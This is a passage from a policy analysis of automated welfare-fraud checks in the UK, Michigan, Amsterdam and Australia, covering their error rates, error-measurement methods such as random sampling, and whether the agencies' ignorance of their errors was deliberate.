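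Both sets were wrong because HMRC had included cases that it had assessed for risk but never opened. It disclosed this in a March 2026 letter, summarised in the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The correction reduced the number of families confirmed as eligible by the end of December from 17,048 to about 12,800. HMRC had also reported only 346 affected claimants in Northern Ireland, when there were about 800. For several months, HMRC had not known how many eligible families it had found. It was not hiding its errors, since the inflated count of eligible families had made the exercise look worse than it was.

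The rest of the change was mainly due to timing. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, so HMRC closed many of their cases first. It had found only about 1,000 claimants ineligible by the end of December, but about 9,600 by the end of February. Reports in December that only 4.3% of claimants had been found fraudulent were misleading because HMRC had yet to decide thousands of cases. Even the final figure does not measure fraud, because it includes people who moved abroad and failed to tell HMRC, whether or not they meant to deceive.

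The audit office's April figure of 38% is based on 9,010 ineligible claims and excludes 507 that HMRC had reopened after claimants asked it to reconsider. HMRC's figure of 40%, or about 9,500 claims, seems to include those 507, which would explain the small gap.

### What HMRC made of silence

In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC treated claimants who did not respond as ineligible by default. In January 2026, Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 enquiries were still open because the claimants had not responded to phone calls or letters. He said they were "deemed to have left the country" and that he expected the final ineligible share to be between 30% and 50%.

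HMRC made about nine-tenths of its decisions that families were ineligible after the end of December, when most of the remaining cases involved people who had not provided evidence. So most of the families it counted as ineligible had probably never replied, or never sent enough proof. Neither the audit office's breakdown nor HMRC's latest table separates these families from those that HMRC had good evidence were living abroad.

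A family's failure to reply was probably better evidence here than in Robodebt. A family that had emigrated might never see the letter, but one still in the UK would probably notice that the payments had stopped. In its internal report, HMRC defended immediate suspension partly on the grounds that it prompted people to make contact.

This did work for a single parent in east Yorkshire, described in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*. She had no passport and had never been to Spain, so when HMRC wrote that she had moved there, she thought the letter was a scam and ignored it. She called after her payment failed to arrive, and HMRC reinstated her claim a week later. But someone who was seriously ill, or who could not find the documents, might not have had their claim reinstated.

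Some decisions were certainly wrong. Marks (2026) wrote to the committee in September that the number of ineligible claimants had fallen from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. Over the same period, HMRC changed some decisions after people sent more evidence. He expected outstanding requests to reduce the ineligible share by perhaps one more percentage point. These corrections cover only people who came forward.

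### What the telephone checks imply about the pilot

HMRC initially said that the rollout found a smaller share of people ineligible than the pilot because HMRC had let people in the rollout confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. Tomlinson said that this meant the two sets of results could not be compared, and that the pilot's results remained HMRC's best assessment of how well the travel data worked.

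At the pilot's rate of 54%, the rollout would have found about 12,800 ineligible claimants, some 3,500 more than HMRC had found by July. If the telephone checks account for the gap, HMRC cleared about 3,500 people who would have failed under the pilot's rules. Some may have been living abroad and given false answers. Marks himself called the approach "high-trust". But others may have been living in the UK and unable to produce the required documents in time, and the pilot would have wrongly counted people like them as ineligible.

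If the rollout's 39% were also the true rate for the pilot, about 600 of the 2,245 people HMRC found ineligible in the pilot would have been eligible. That number is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the true rate could be between the two rates or outside them. But to keep the pilot's figure as its best assessment, HMRC must assume that nearly all of the extra people it cleared were actually ineligible.

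The telephone checks may not be the main cause. Payroll checks cleared 13% of matches in the pilot and 22% in the rollout, while the share confirmed as eligible in other ways rose only from 34% to 37%. HMRC noted that the later payroll check was less robust and favoured the claimant. However, the two routes overlapped, and Tomlinson (2026) said in another written answer, *Child Benefit*, that HMRC could not completely separate people cleared through payroll records from those who had sent evidence. The five-year window may also have brought in more families who had never left or had returned long before.

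### What HMRC could not tell the auditors

HMRC could not calculate average reinstatement times, but its monthly totals give a minimum wait for some families. HMRC had suspended all the claims by the end of October and did not confirm about 1,600 of the eligible ones until January or later, so these families waited at least two months for a decision. HMRC backdated the payments, but the families had to manage without them while they waited.

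HMRC also could not say how many people had received the 73-question form, because it could not easily extract the number from its data, though it believed the majority had. It had little evidence of how much its October and November changes had helped claimants.

HMRC instead pointed the auditors to the low numbers of complaints and compensation payments, both of which depend on people coming forward. It had compensated 51 people, fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families whose payments it had stopped, and expected to make few further payments because no complaints were outstanding. But between August and February, it handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for every suspended claim.

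The National Audit Office made six recommendations, and Marks said HMRC would implement all of them. The auditors asked HMRC to monitor claimants' experience alongside its compliance results, make it easier for eligible people to prove their case, and reassess the risks if it cannot get the staff it planned for. They also asked it to analyse how the risks differ between groups of claimants, an analysis that might have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland. They still encouraged HMRC to try new ways of tackling fraud and error. They did not ask it to find out how many of the people who never replied were eligible.

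### The restart in 2026

HMRC started opening enquiries again in March 2026, with no more than 50 a week at first. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to check whether they understood the process. HMRC put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. It also asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. If claimants did not reply within a month, HMRC suspended their payments and gave them another month to send evidence.

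By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reported that almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible families, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% was calculated from a total that includes families whom the payroll check cleared after their payments had stopped, and the new process removes such families before HMRC opens an enquiry. Without them, the ineligible share in the first rollout was also about half. Apart from the restored payroll check, the early results therefore do not show that HMRC has become better at choosing whom to investigate. The ineligible share could still rise as HMRC closes more cases, because the cases it closed early in the first rollout were mostly those of eligible families.

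HMRC had expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims and save £128 million in the first year, but the first rollout found fewer than half as many and saved about £60 million. Marks now expects total savings to fall short of the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is working with the Home Office on proposals that include searching a longer period of travel data. HMRC says it will exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began and avoid investigating the same people again.

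## Could the agencies have measured their errors?

HMRC never established how many of the families who did not reply were eligible, and the Australian department never modelled how many of its debts were too high. These gaps are harder to excuse because another agency did count its errors. After making tens of thousands of automated fraud findings, Michigan's unemployment agency had its staff review the cases and count how many they could not support.

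### Michigan's review of its own fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and went online in October 2013. For the next 22 months, it could find a benefit claimant guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment and collected them by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article republished by Government Technology.

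In 2016, instead of taking a sample, the agency's staff reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that 93% of the findings were wrong. In 2017 staff began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged and officials had helped decide. By 3 May they had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

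The 93% therefore applies only to the fully automated cases. If the rest of the second group had the same rate as the cases reviewed by May, the rate for all 50,000 or so would be about two-thirds. The cases that reached officials may already have differed from the fully automated ones, so the lower rate in the second group does not prove that officials caught half of the computer's mistakes.

A reversal meant that the agency could not support its accusation, but did not prove the person innocent. In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefit. This was much the same mistake as in Robodebt. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this averaging, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often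 reluctant to do.

The agency decided in only 5% of the reversals that there had been no overpayment at all. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming. But another 15% happened because staff reached the claimant and learned something new, so the agency may also have confirmed some wrong findings against people it could not reach.

It is hard to say which outside pressure made the agency do this work. Claimants filed a class action in state court in 2015, others sued in federal court, and state legislators held hearings in 2016. After the 93% figure came out, the congressman Sander Levin called for a review of all the remaining cases. Then, on 11 January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money from people in the disputed cases unless staff had individually reviewed and confirmed the finding (Associated Press, 2017). Lawyers for both sides had agreed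 to the order, which gave the state a financial reason to finish counting, since it could no longer collect on a case nobody had checked.

Until then, the state had a financial incentive not to look for errors. Levin noted that the state fund that received penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The state later announced $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*.

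The state auditor had found earlier, in February 2016, that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure covered only people who appealed. A second audit that April found that the agency had not properly notified many of the accused, who therefore could not appeal in time. The implied error rate of 92% turned out to almost match the rate for fully automated cases, but it was nearly twice the rate for cases with staff involvement. Nobody could have known which group the 92% figure described until the agency checked the cases that had not gone to appeal.

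The agency could have started checking its fraud findings much sooner. In April 2014 a judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had told the agency that he had quit his job. The agency had already refused him benefits for quitting, so it must have received his report, but MiDAS evidently did not have it. That July another judge blamed the system's "inability to read fact-finding information". Checking a few hundred findings then would have shown whether such cases were rare, more than a year before the automated findings ended in August 2015.

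### Programmes that check a random sample all the time

Michigan carried out one large review, years late, but some benefit programmes check their decisions continuously. Federal regulations require each US state to draw random samples of households receiving food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Reviewers go through each household's file again, interview the household, and confirm its income and other circumstances with outside sources. Federal staff then repeat some of these reviews, because a state has an interest in finding few errors.

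The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses the results to calculate a payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments, according to USDA (2026). It was 10.93% the year before, and USDA (2025) noted that the rate does not measure fraud.

States draw a second sample from households whose applications they refused or whose benefits they stopped. Reviewers check whether the decision was right and whether the state followed procedure, including giving proper notice. The resulting "case and procedural error rate" counts correct decisions that were badly handled as well as wrong ones, so it overstates how many people lost benefits they were entitled to. But it covers people the other rate leaves out.

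States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their residents' benefits, depending on the rate, in most cases from October 2027. Paying an eligible family too little adds to a state's error rate and may increase what it has to pay, but wrongly refusing the family does not, because there is then no payment in the sample to count as an error. The new rules give states a reason to demand more proof from applicants, even if some eligible people then fail to provide it.

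Unemployment insurance has a similar programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. States draw random samples of paid and refused claims every week, and investigators contact claimants and employers to establish what the decision should have been. Under the programme's long-standing design, most states investigate only about 480 paid claims and 450 refusals a year. Michigan took part while MiDAS was running. But the samples come from current payments and refusals, and were not designed to test the fraud findings that MiDAS also made on claims going back to 2007.

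In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, also estimates fraud and error by sampling. Its samples covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP estimated that it overpaid 6.0% of its spending on benefits other than the State Pension. It put underpayments caused by official mistakes at £1.2 billion, and reported separately that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion because of their own errors. These figures cover only errors in the amounts DWP paid to people on benefits, so they do not measure how often it wrongly stopped or refused a claim.

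Random sampling does not settle whose fault an error is, either. DWP sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits even though its own records show they receive those benefits. The auditors have objected to this since 2018-19. They think DWP should count such overpayments, worth £62 million in 2025-26, as its own mistakes.

### Why Amsterdam dropped its model

An agency can also measure errors before a system affects anyone. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a machine-learning model for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the tests in detail.

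The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about an applicant, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city had trained it on past investigations, in which more than half of the applications were labelled as worth investigating, although staff flagged only about 7% of applications in normal work.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to know how the wrong flags fell on different groups, which depends on how one counts them. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

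| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Both were true because the groups differed in the share of applications worth investigating, which can be calculated from the table as about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. When these shares differ, making one measure of error more equal between groups generally makes another less equal.

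The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It weighted the training cases differently depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Before the pilot, Amsterdam officials said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than a staff member at spotting applications to investigate.

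Neither expectation was met when the city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation was warranted hardly changed. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the system.

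Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal in bias harder to explain. Officials still had an answer within months because they had decided beforehand which errors to count. HMRC's pilot also produced data on wrong flags, but HMRC did not treat that data as a measure of performance.

Amsterdam's figures have their own weakness because their ground truth was a staff judgement that an application deserved investigation, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. A person judged "worth investigating" could turn out to be fully entitled, so more entitled people probably came under suspicion than the table suggests.

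### The data that the UK department lacked

DWP faced a harder problem when it tried to compare errors between groups. It uses a machine-learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for new claimants awaiting their first payment. The model sends high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them.

According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials receive a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk, as well as those it flagged. They are not shown the scores or told that the model sent the case. This is a good way to measure errors because DWP can estimate both how often the model is wrong about the people it flags and how much fraud it misses.

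Equality law covers nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but DWP could test only age. It asks Universal Credit claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, and it does not analyse a characteristic unless at least 70% of people have answered. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered. The threshold has a sound purpose, because if people who commit fraud are less likely to answer, an analysis of those who did could be badly misleading. DWP instead looked at age and three other details it had on file.

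| Group, compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16-24, with 35-44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45-54, with 35-44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55-65, with 35-44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

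A flag counted as correct here if an official then refused the advance. DWP noted that flags on UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct. The two groups therefore had similar false discovery rates, the measure that Amsterdam decided against. On Amsterdam's measure, the likelihood of being wrongly flagged, non-UK nationals fared much worse. They were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged and their flags were no more accurate, so they were roughly 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio was more than 2.8.

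DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it. It called the result for couples "good" because both ratios were below one, although a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. Overall, DWP judged that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment.

An internal analysis from February 2024 had reported statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered: age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In 2025 DWP no longer treated its data on illness, couples and nationality as evidence about protected characteristics. That was more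 careful, but it left fewer official findings about discrimination. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as reported by Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

DWP also published ratios between groups without the underlying percentages, an omission that the missing equality data cannot explain. As a result, outsiders can only roughly estimate the share of all flags that were wrong. DWP found that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample, and it estimated that fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of £800 million in advances, or 7.5%. If the fraud rate in the random sample was no higher than that, officials refused at most 22% of flagged requests and approved at least 78%. The true figure could be quite different, partly because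 other controls stop some fraud before DWP pays. The harm from these wrong flags seems to have been small, since the median delay was one day.

DWP has given a figure of this kind for another programme, Targeted Case Reviews, which checks Universal Credit claims that seem likely to be incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. In the other 80% of cases, people went through a review although their claim was correct.

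Outside checks in 2026 added little public evidence. The IMA, a watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It took no further action after DWP data that it cannot publish reassured it (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The following month, IBTimes UK reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

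### What 400 cases would show

An agency that wants to know only how many of its flags are wrong does not need equality data or a review of every case. It can pick some flagged cases at random, have someone investigate each one thoroughly, and calculate the share that were wrong. If that share is *p* and the number of cases is *n*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If half of 400 sampled cases are wrong, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400), or 4.9 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 45% and 55%.

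| Cases investigated | Margin if 50% are wrong | Margin if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | ±1.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

The total number of flags hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 400 is about as informative for Robodebt's hundreds of thousands of debts as for HMRC's 23,794 suspended claims. If the Australian department had followed the Ombudsman's suggestion to test a sample of its debts, 400 would have been enough to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 40%.

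The same 400 cases would also give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, because the agency would not need to know exactly how many claimants were entitled. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 claimants, the rate would be about 1.5% whether 97,000 or 99,000 of them were entitled.

It costs much more to find out how many ineligible people the system missed. In the example, they made up about 0.5% of the people without a flag, so a random sample of 400 would include about two of them. To estimate that share to within a tenth of a percentage point, the agency would have to investigate almost 20,000 people. This is a good reason for an agency not to know how much fraud it misses, but it doesn't apply to wrong accusations, which make up a far larger share of the people the system flagged.

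Comparisons between groups also need larger samples. Northern Ireland accounted for 826 of HMRC's suspended claims, so a random sample of 400 would have included only about 14 from there. HMRC would have had to sample Northern Ireland separately. Even 400 flags from each of two groups might not be enough. In Amsterdam's original model, the false discovery rates were 39.6% and 33.3%, and the margin of error on that 6.3-point difference would be about 6.7 points with samples of that size.

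### What an audit costs

Measuring the errors would mainly have required staff time. If each investigation took two working days, including calls to employers and chasing replies, 400 cases would have taken 800 working days, or nearly four people working for a year. Before Robodebt, the Australian department completed about 20,000 manual investigations a year, so a sample of 400 would have been 2% of its normal work. Michigan's staff reviewed 14,454 cases in about the first four months of 2017, although many reviews were probably quick because a missing weekly wage record was enough to reverse a finding.

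A careful audit also burdens the people in it, many of whom will have done nothing wrong. Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, call people in for meetings and visit their homes. In its first test, the city at least made sure that nobody could lose money as a result. Auditing people who never answered a letter is more intrusive, because the agency has to ask employers, schools or neighbours about them and may need legal authority to do so.

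Privacy law limits who can check these systems for errors. Amsterdam could not give Lighthouse Reports data on individual applicants, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and shared only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and when the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. An audit office with a legal right to see the files would not have had to rely on the city to run the tests.

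Testing for discrimination raises another privacy problem, because an agency has to hold data on nationality or ethnicity that it could misuse. The Dutch tax authority broke the law by using nationality to help choose whom to check. An agency could keep such data away from the model and the officials who decide cases, or ask only the people in an audit sample for it. If the sample were a few hundred people, staff could follow up with those who did not answer, although some would still refuse.

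Missing records are the most serious obstacle to measuring errors, and the agencies made it worse. When Michigan moved to MiDAS, some old records did not transfer properly and others were permanently lost. In 2015 a supervisor at the state's hearing system took an appeal away from a judge because the agency could not re-create its June 2013 decision. MiDAS also could not read documents that claimants had faxed and staff had scanned into a separate system. In Australia, some employers had closed by the time anyone asked them for payslips.

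Unresolved cases can add more uncertainty than a small sample does. Suppose auditors pick 400 cases and cannot establish the facts in 60 of them. Of the 340 they resolve, 170 turn out to be wrong, an error rate of 50%. The rate for all 400 could be as low as 42.5% if the 60 unresolved decisions were all right, or as high as 57.5% if they were all wrong, before adding the margin of error. That range would still be narrow enough to show that the agency should not take people's money just because a system flagged them. An agency that samples every month, as the US programmes do, also has fewer unresolved cases, because it asks for last month's payslips instead of ones from five years ago.

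## Which reasons recur, and was the ignorance deliberate?

A careful audit of 400 cases would have taken about four people one year, so cost alone cannot explain why Michigan counted its errors only after claimants had sued, or why the Australian, Dutch and British agencies never counted all of theirs. The records suggest seven other reasons.

In the table, "documented" means an inquiry, an auditor, a court or the agency's own papers establish that the condition existed. "Inferred" means known facts suggest that it did. "No evidence" means the main inquiries, audits and news reports show no sign of the condition, though it may still have existed.

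| Reason | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | HMRC's Child Benefit checks | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that count savings and leave out errors | Documented | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Definitions that turn an error into a success | Documented | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Burden of proof moved to the public | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
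| Responsibility split between bodies | Documented | Documented | Documented | No evidence |
| Warnings that did not travel upward | Documented | Documented | No evidence | Inferred |
| Fear of legal or financial liability | Documented | Inferred | No evidence | No evidence |
| Missing skills or records | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |

Some entries are hard to classify. HMRC counted eligible claims during the rollout, but it had no target or direct measure for how the checks affected the families who made them. Its staff made important decisions without consulting senior managers, but there is no sign that those managers left a warning unanswered. Michigan's penalties brought in a great deal of money, but no document setting a target for them has surfaced.

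### What the cases have in common

All four agencies made people disprove an accusation, and all four lacked skills or records needed to check it. These two conditions are closely connected. An agency that stops asking employers for payslips saves staff time but also loses the evidence that would show which accusations are wrong, even if nobody intends that.

Definitions can have a similar effect. According to the Tweede Kamer, the second Dutch inquiry concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. Once officials record both as fraud, a rising fraud count looks like proof that the policy is working.

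Split responsibility is harder to interpret. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* argues that dividing Robodebt between two Australian departments "created strategic ignorance" and allowed plausible deniability, because the department that saw the legal problem was not the one running the scheme. The British checks had a similar gap, but there is no sign that it was deliberate. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had to tell the board overseeing the data sharing about changes it made during the pilot but not about later ones. The board has since introduced an annual check in which organisations must declare any changes.

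Fear of liability is documented only in Australia. On 21 January 2017, as talk of a class action over Robodebt began, Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, wrote in an email that the department might need legal advice very quickly, but that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by asking outside lawyers. In Michigan, legal risk had the opposite effect, because the court order gave the agency a reason to review its cases.

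A condition can be present in all four cases without having caused the missing figures. US states that run food stamps also have money at stake and ask households for proof, but they estimate their errors every year because federal rules require it.

### Four explanations of organisational ignorance

The seven reasons describe conditions inside an agency. Whether anyone meant to stay ignorant is a separate question, and scholars have offered several answers.

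The sociologist Linsey McGoey developed the idea of strategic ignorance. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) treats ignorance as a "productive asset", useful for denying liability among other things, and disputes the usual view that it is an obstacle to power. *Ignorance as asset and strategic outcome* (Conversable Economist, 2012) explains the idea as meaning that people sometimes prefer to remain ignorant. One of McGoey's examples is the pressure that Tony Blair, as British prime minister, put on his attorney general to halt a bribery investigation into the defence company BAE Systems. She calls the ability to halt such an inquiry "a type of institutional strategic ignorance", according to *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (University of Essex, 2019). If this explanation is right, we would expect officials who suspect bad news to avoid ordering studies,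 turn down evidence even when it is free, and stop reviews that are nearly finished.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and reached a different conclusion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she wrote that engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, the engineers gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Where deviance has been normalised, a bad practice is likely to have grown in small steps, and people are likely to have written about it openly because they saw nothing to hide.

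The political scientist Christopher Hood argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that much of what governments do makes sense as an attempt to avoid blame. Officials can try to control how the public sees a failure, pass responsibility to someone else, or follow fixed procedures that leave no individual responsible for a decision. An official who is avoiding blame may know exactly what is wrong, but is mainly concerned with whether the public will find out and who will have to answer for the failure.

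The simplest explanation is that the agency lacked the staff, skills or data to find out. If so, it should welcome free evidence and do better when it gets help. Its mistakes should also sometimes make it look better than it is and sometimes worse.

### Did the agencies welcome free evidence?

HMRC comes closest to an organisation that merely lacked capacity. It commissioned an internal audit soon after the problems emerged. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marks, wrote to MPs that he welcomed the audit office's report. The letter alone would be weak evidence, but HMRC had also changed its procedure within weeks, long before the auditors published anything. It overstated the pilot's success in one letter to MPs, but it also made its record look worse by overstating, for months, the number of eligible families whose payments it had stopped.

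HMRC still missed some evidence it already had. At the start of the pilot it invited claimants to telephone interviews, but few took part, so it dropped the interviews. It could have asked why people were not responding before treating silence as a sign that they had left the country.

HMRC also knew that the check would harm some eligible families. In its equality assessment, it predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for them and judged this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. HMRC usually suspended payments at once in similar small-scale checks. It then applied a practice that had seemed acceptable for small numbers to almost 24,000 families, which fits Vaughan's explanation well.

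In 2014, judges threw out fraud findings made by Michigan's agency and described what was wrong with its system, so the agency had evidence of the problem without having to gather it. It kept making automated findings for another year. That looks like avoidance, but an overstretched agency might have done the same if it treated each ruling as an isolated case. The available records do not show what its managers thought.

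The Dutch evidence on whether the ignorance was deliberate is mixed. A manager in the Benefits department asked Sandra Palmen to examine the department's most troubling file, which someone trying not to know would be unlikely to do. The managers also discussed her advice and acted on part of it. Two years later, an employee asked a colleague not to circulate the memo further. That request is easier to explain as blame avoidance, although the employee gave an innocent reason.

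In Australia, the department repeatedly turned down offers of evidence. RealKM Magazine's *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025) reports that it rejected proposals for meetings from the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations and the people they help. The department also had the tribunal's decisions and warnings from its own staff, and the Ombudsman had told it how to test a sample. Lack of capacity cannot explain all of this, because reading a tribunal decision takes an hour or two.

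### Why did PwC's review stop?

The department paid PwC for a review, but the report was never delivered. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the report was stopped to keep the facts from the public, which is a different motive from the strategic ignorance the case seems to show. Jason McNamara, who managed the review for the department, testified that his superiors were very worried about leaks and freedom of information requests. PwC's slides were safer because they were attached to a cabinet submission, which the department could keep in a restricted store. The commission accepted this explanation and found that the slides had fully revealed the facts to the minister.

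The commission also thought it more likely than not that Golightly had stopped the report without involving Kathryn Campbell, the secretary. In June 2017, an official in another division asked McNamara whether PwC had submitted a report. McNamara testified that the division was "making mischief", because it knew Golightly would not hand over a report even if she had one.

On this account, the people in charge knew what PwC had found and wanted few others to know, as Hood would expect. It is less clearly a case of strategic ignorance, because nobody at the top remained ignorant. The royal commission had read the evidence differently. It considered the report far more critical than the slides, but McNamara described the report as "just like more words".

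The decision about legal advice is a better example of strategic ignorance. On the evening of Golightly's email about scaring the horses, the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, told Golightly she did not believe the department had legal advice covering the whole process. Two days later, Musolino recommended an external review if the department wanted assurance. Golightly had not yet received an unwelcome answer that she could hide, and she decided against the review that might have given her one.

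Before Golightly's decision, the department's lawyers had drafted instructions for outside counsel, but they thought they needed a request from the part of the department that ran the scheme. While they waited for it, the Ombudsman's investigation took up more and more of their time. The royal commission had blamed Campbell for stopping this work, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that she had. It pointed to an email of 20 January in which she wrote that the department had to make sure the scheme was "in accordance with the law".

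### How well does each explanation fit Robodebt?

Lack of capacity explains much of how the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission listed the main factors that contributed to Mark Withnell's misconduct in 2015, including his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and Golightly's pressure on staff to deliver. People who do not know that the law requires fortnightly earnings have less reason to check how often a yearly average misstates those earnings.

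Vaughan's idea of normalisation helps to explain why others accepted the plan. Officials had used averaging as a last resort for decades, and by the time the cabinet committee approved the scheme, some at Social Services had come to accept that automatic averaging was no different in principle. But normalisation does not explain why Withnell removed the references to averaging from the proposal, since someone who regarded the practice as normal would have had no need to hide it. Vaughan also describes a gradual process, whereas the use of averaging increased suddenly.

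Once the scheme came under public attack, officials behaved more as McGoey and Hood would expect. They withheld legal advice, relied on prepared media lines and left tribunal decisions unchallenged while continuing to average. The earlier failure to estimate an error rate is harder to classify. No known document shows a superior refusing a proposal for such a study for fear of the result.

### The dispute among scholars

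*Ignoring harm, saving face* (Hannah and Botterill, 2025) makes the strongest case that the ignorance was strategic. Drawing on evidence given to the royal commission, it argues that many public servants had direct evidence that the scheme was illegal and inaccurate, and that senior executives "went to great lengths" to avoid acknowledging this or putting it in writing.

RealKM Magazine summarises the four strategies that Hannah and Botterill identify in Robodebt. Officials avoided consultation. They learned what not to ask, so staff at Social Services showed little curiosity about a scheme they regarded as another department's business. They kept inconvenient knowledge out of documents by softening their written objections and telling staff not to put things in writing. They also used misleading accounts of the scheme and concentrated on things that did not matter, such as how the website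 worked. Hannah and Botterill accept that governments often have blind spots because of limited capacity, ideology or ordinary bias, but they consider Robodebt more than a blind spot because the avoidance was repeated and strategic.

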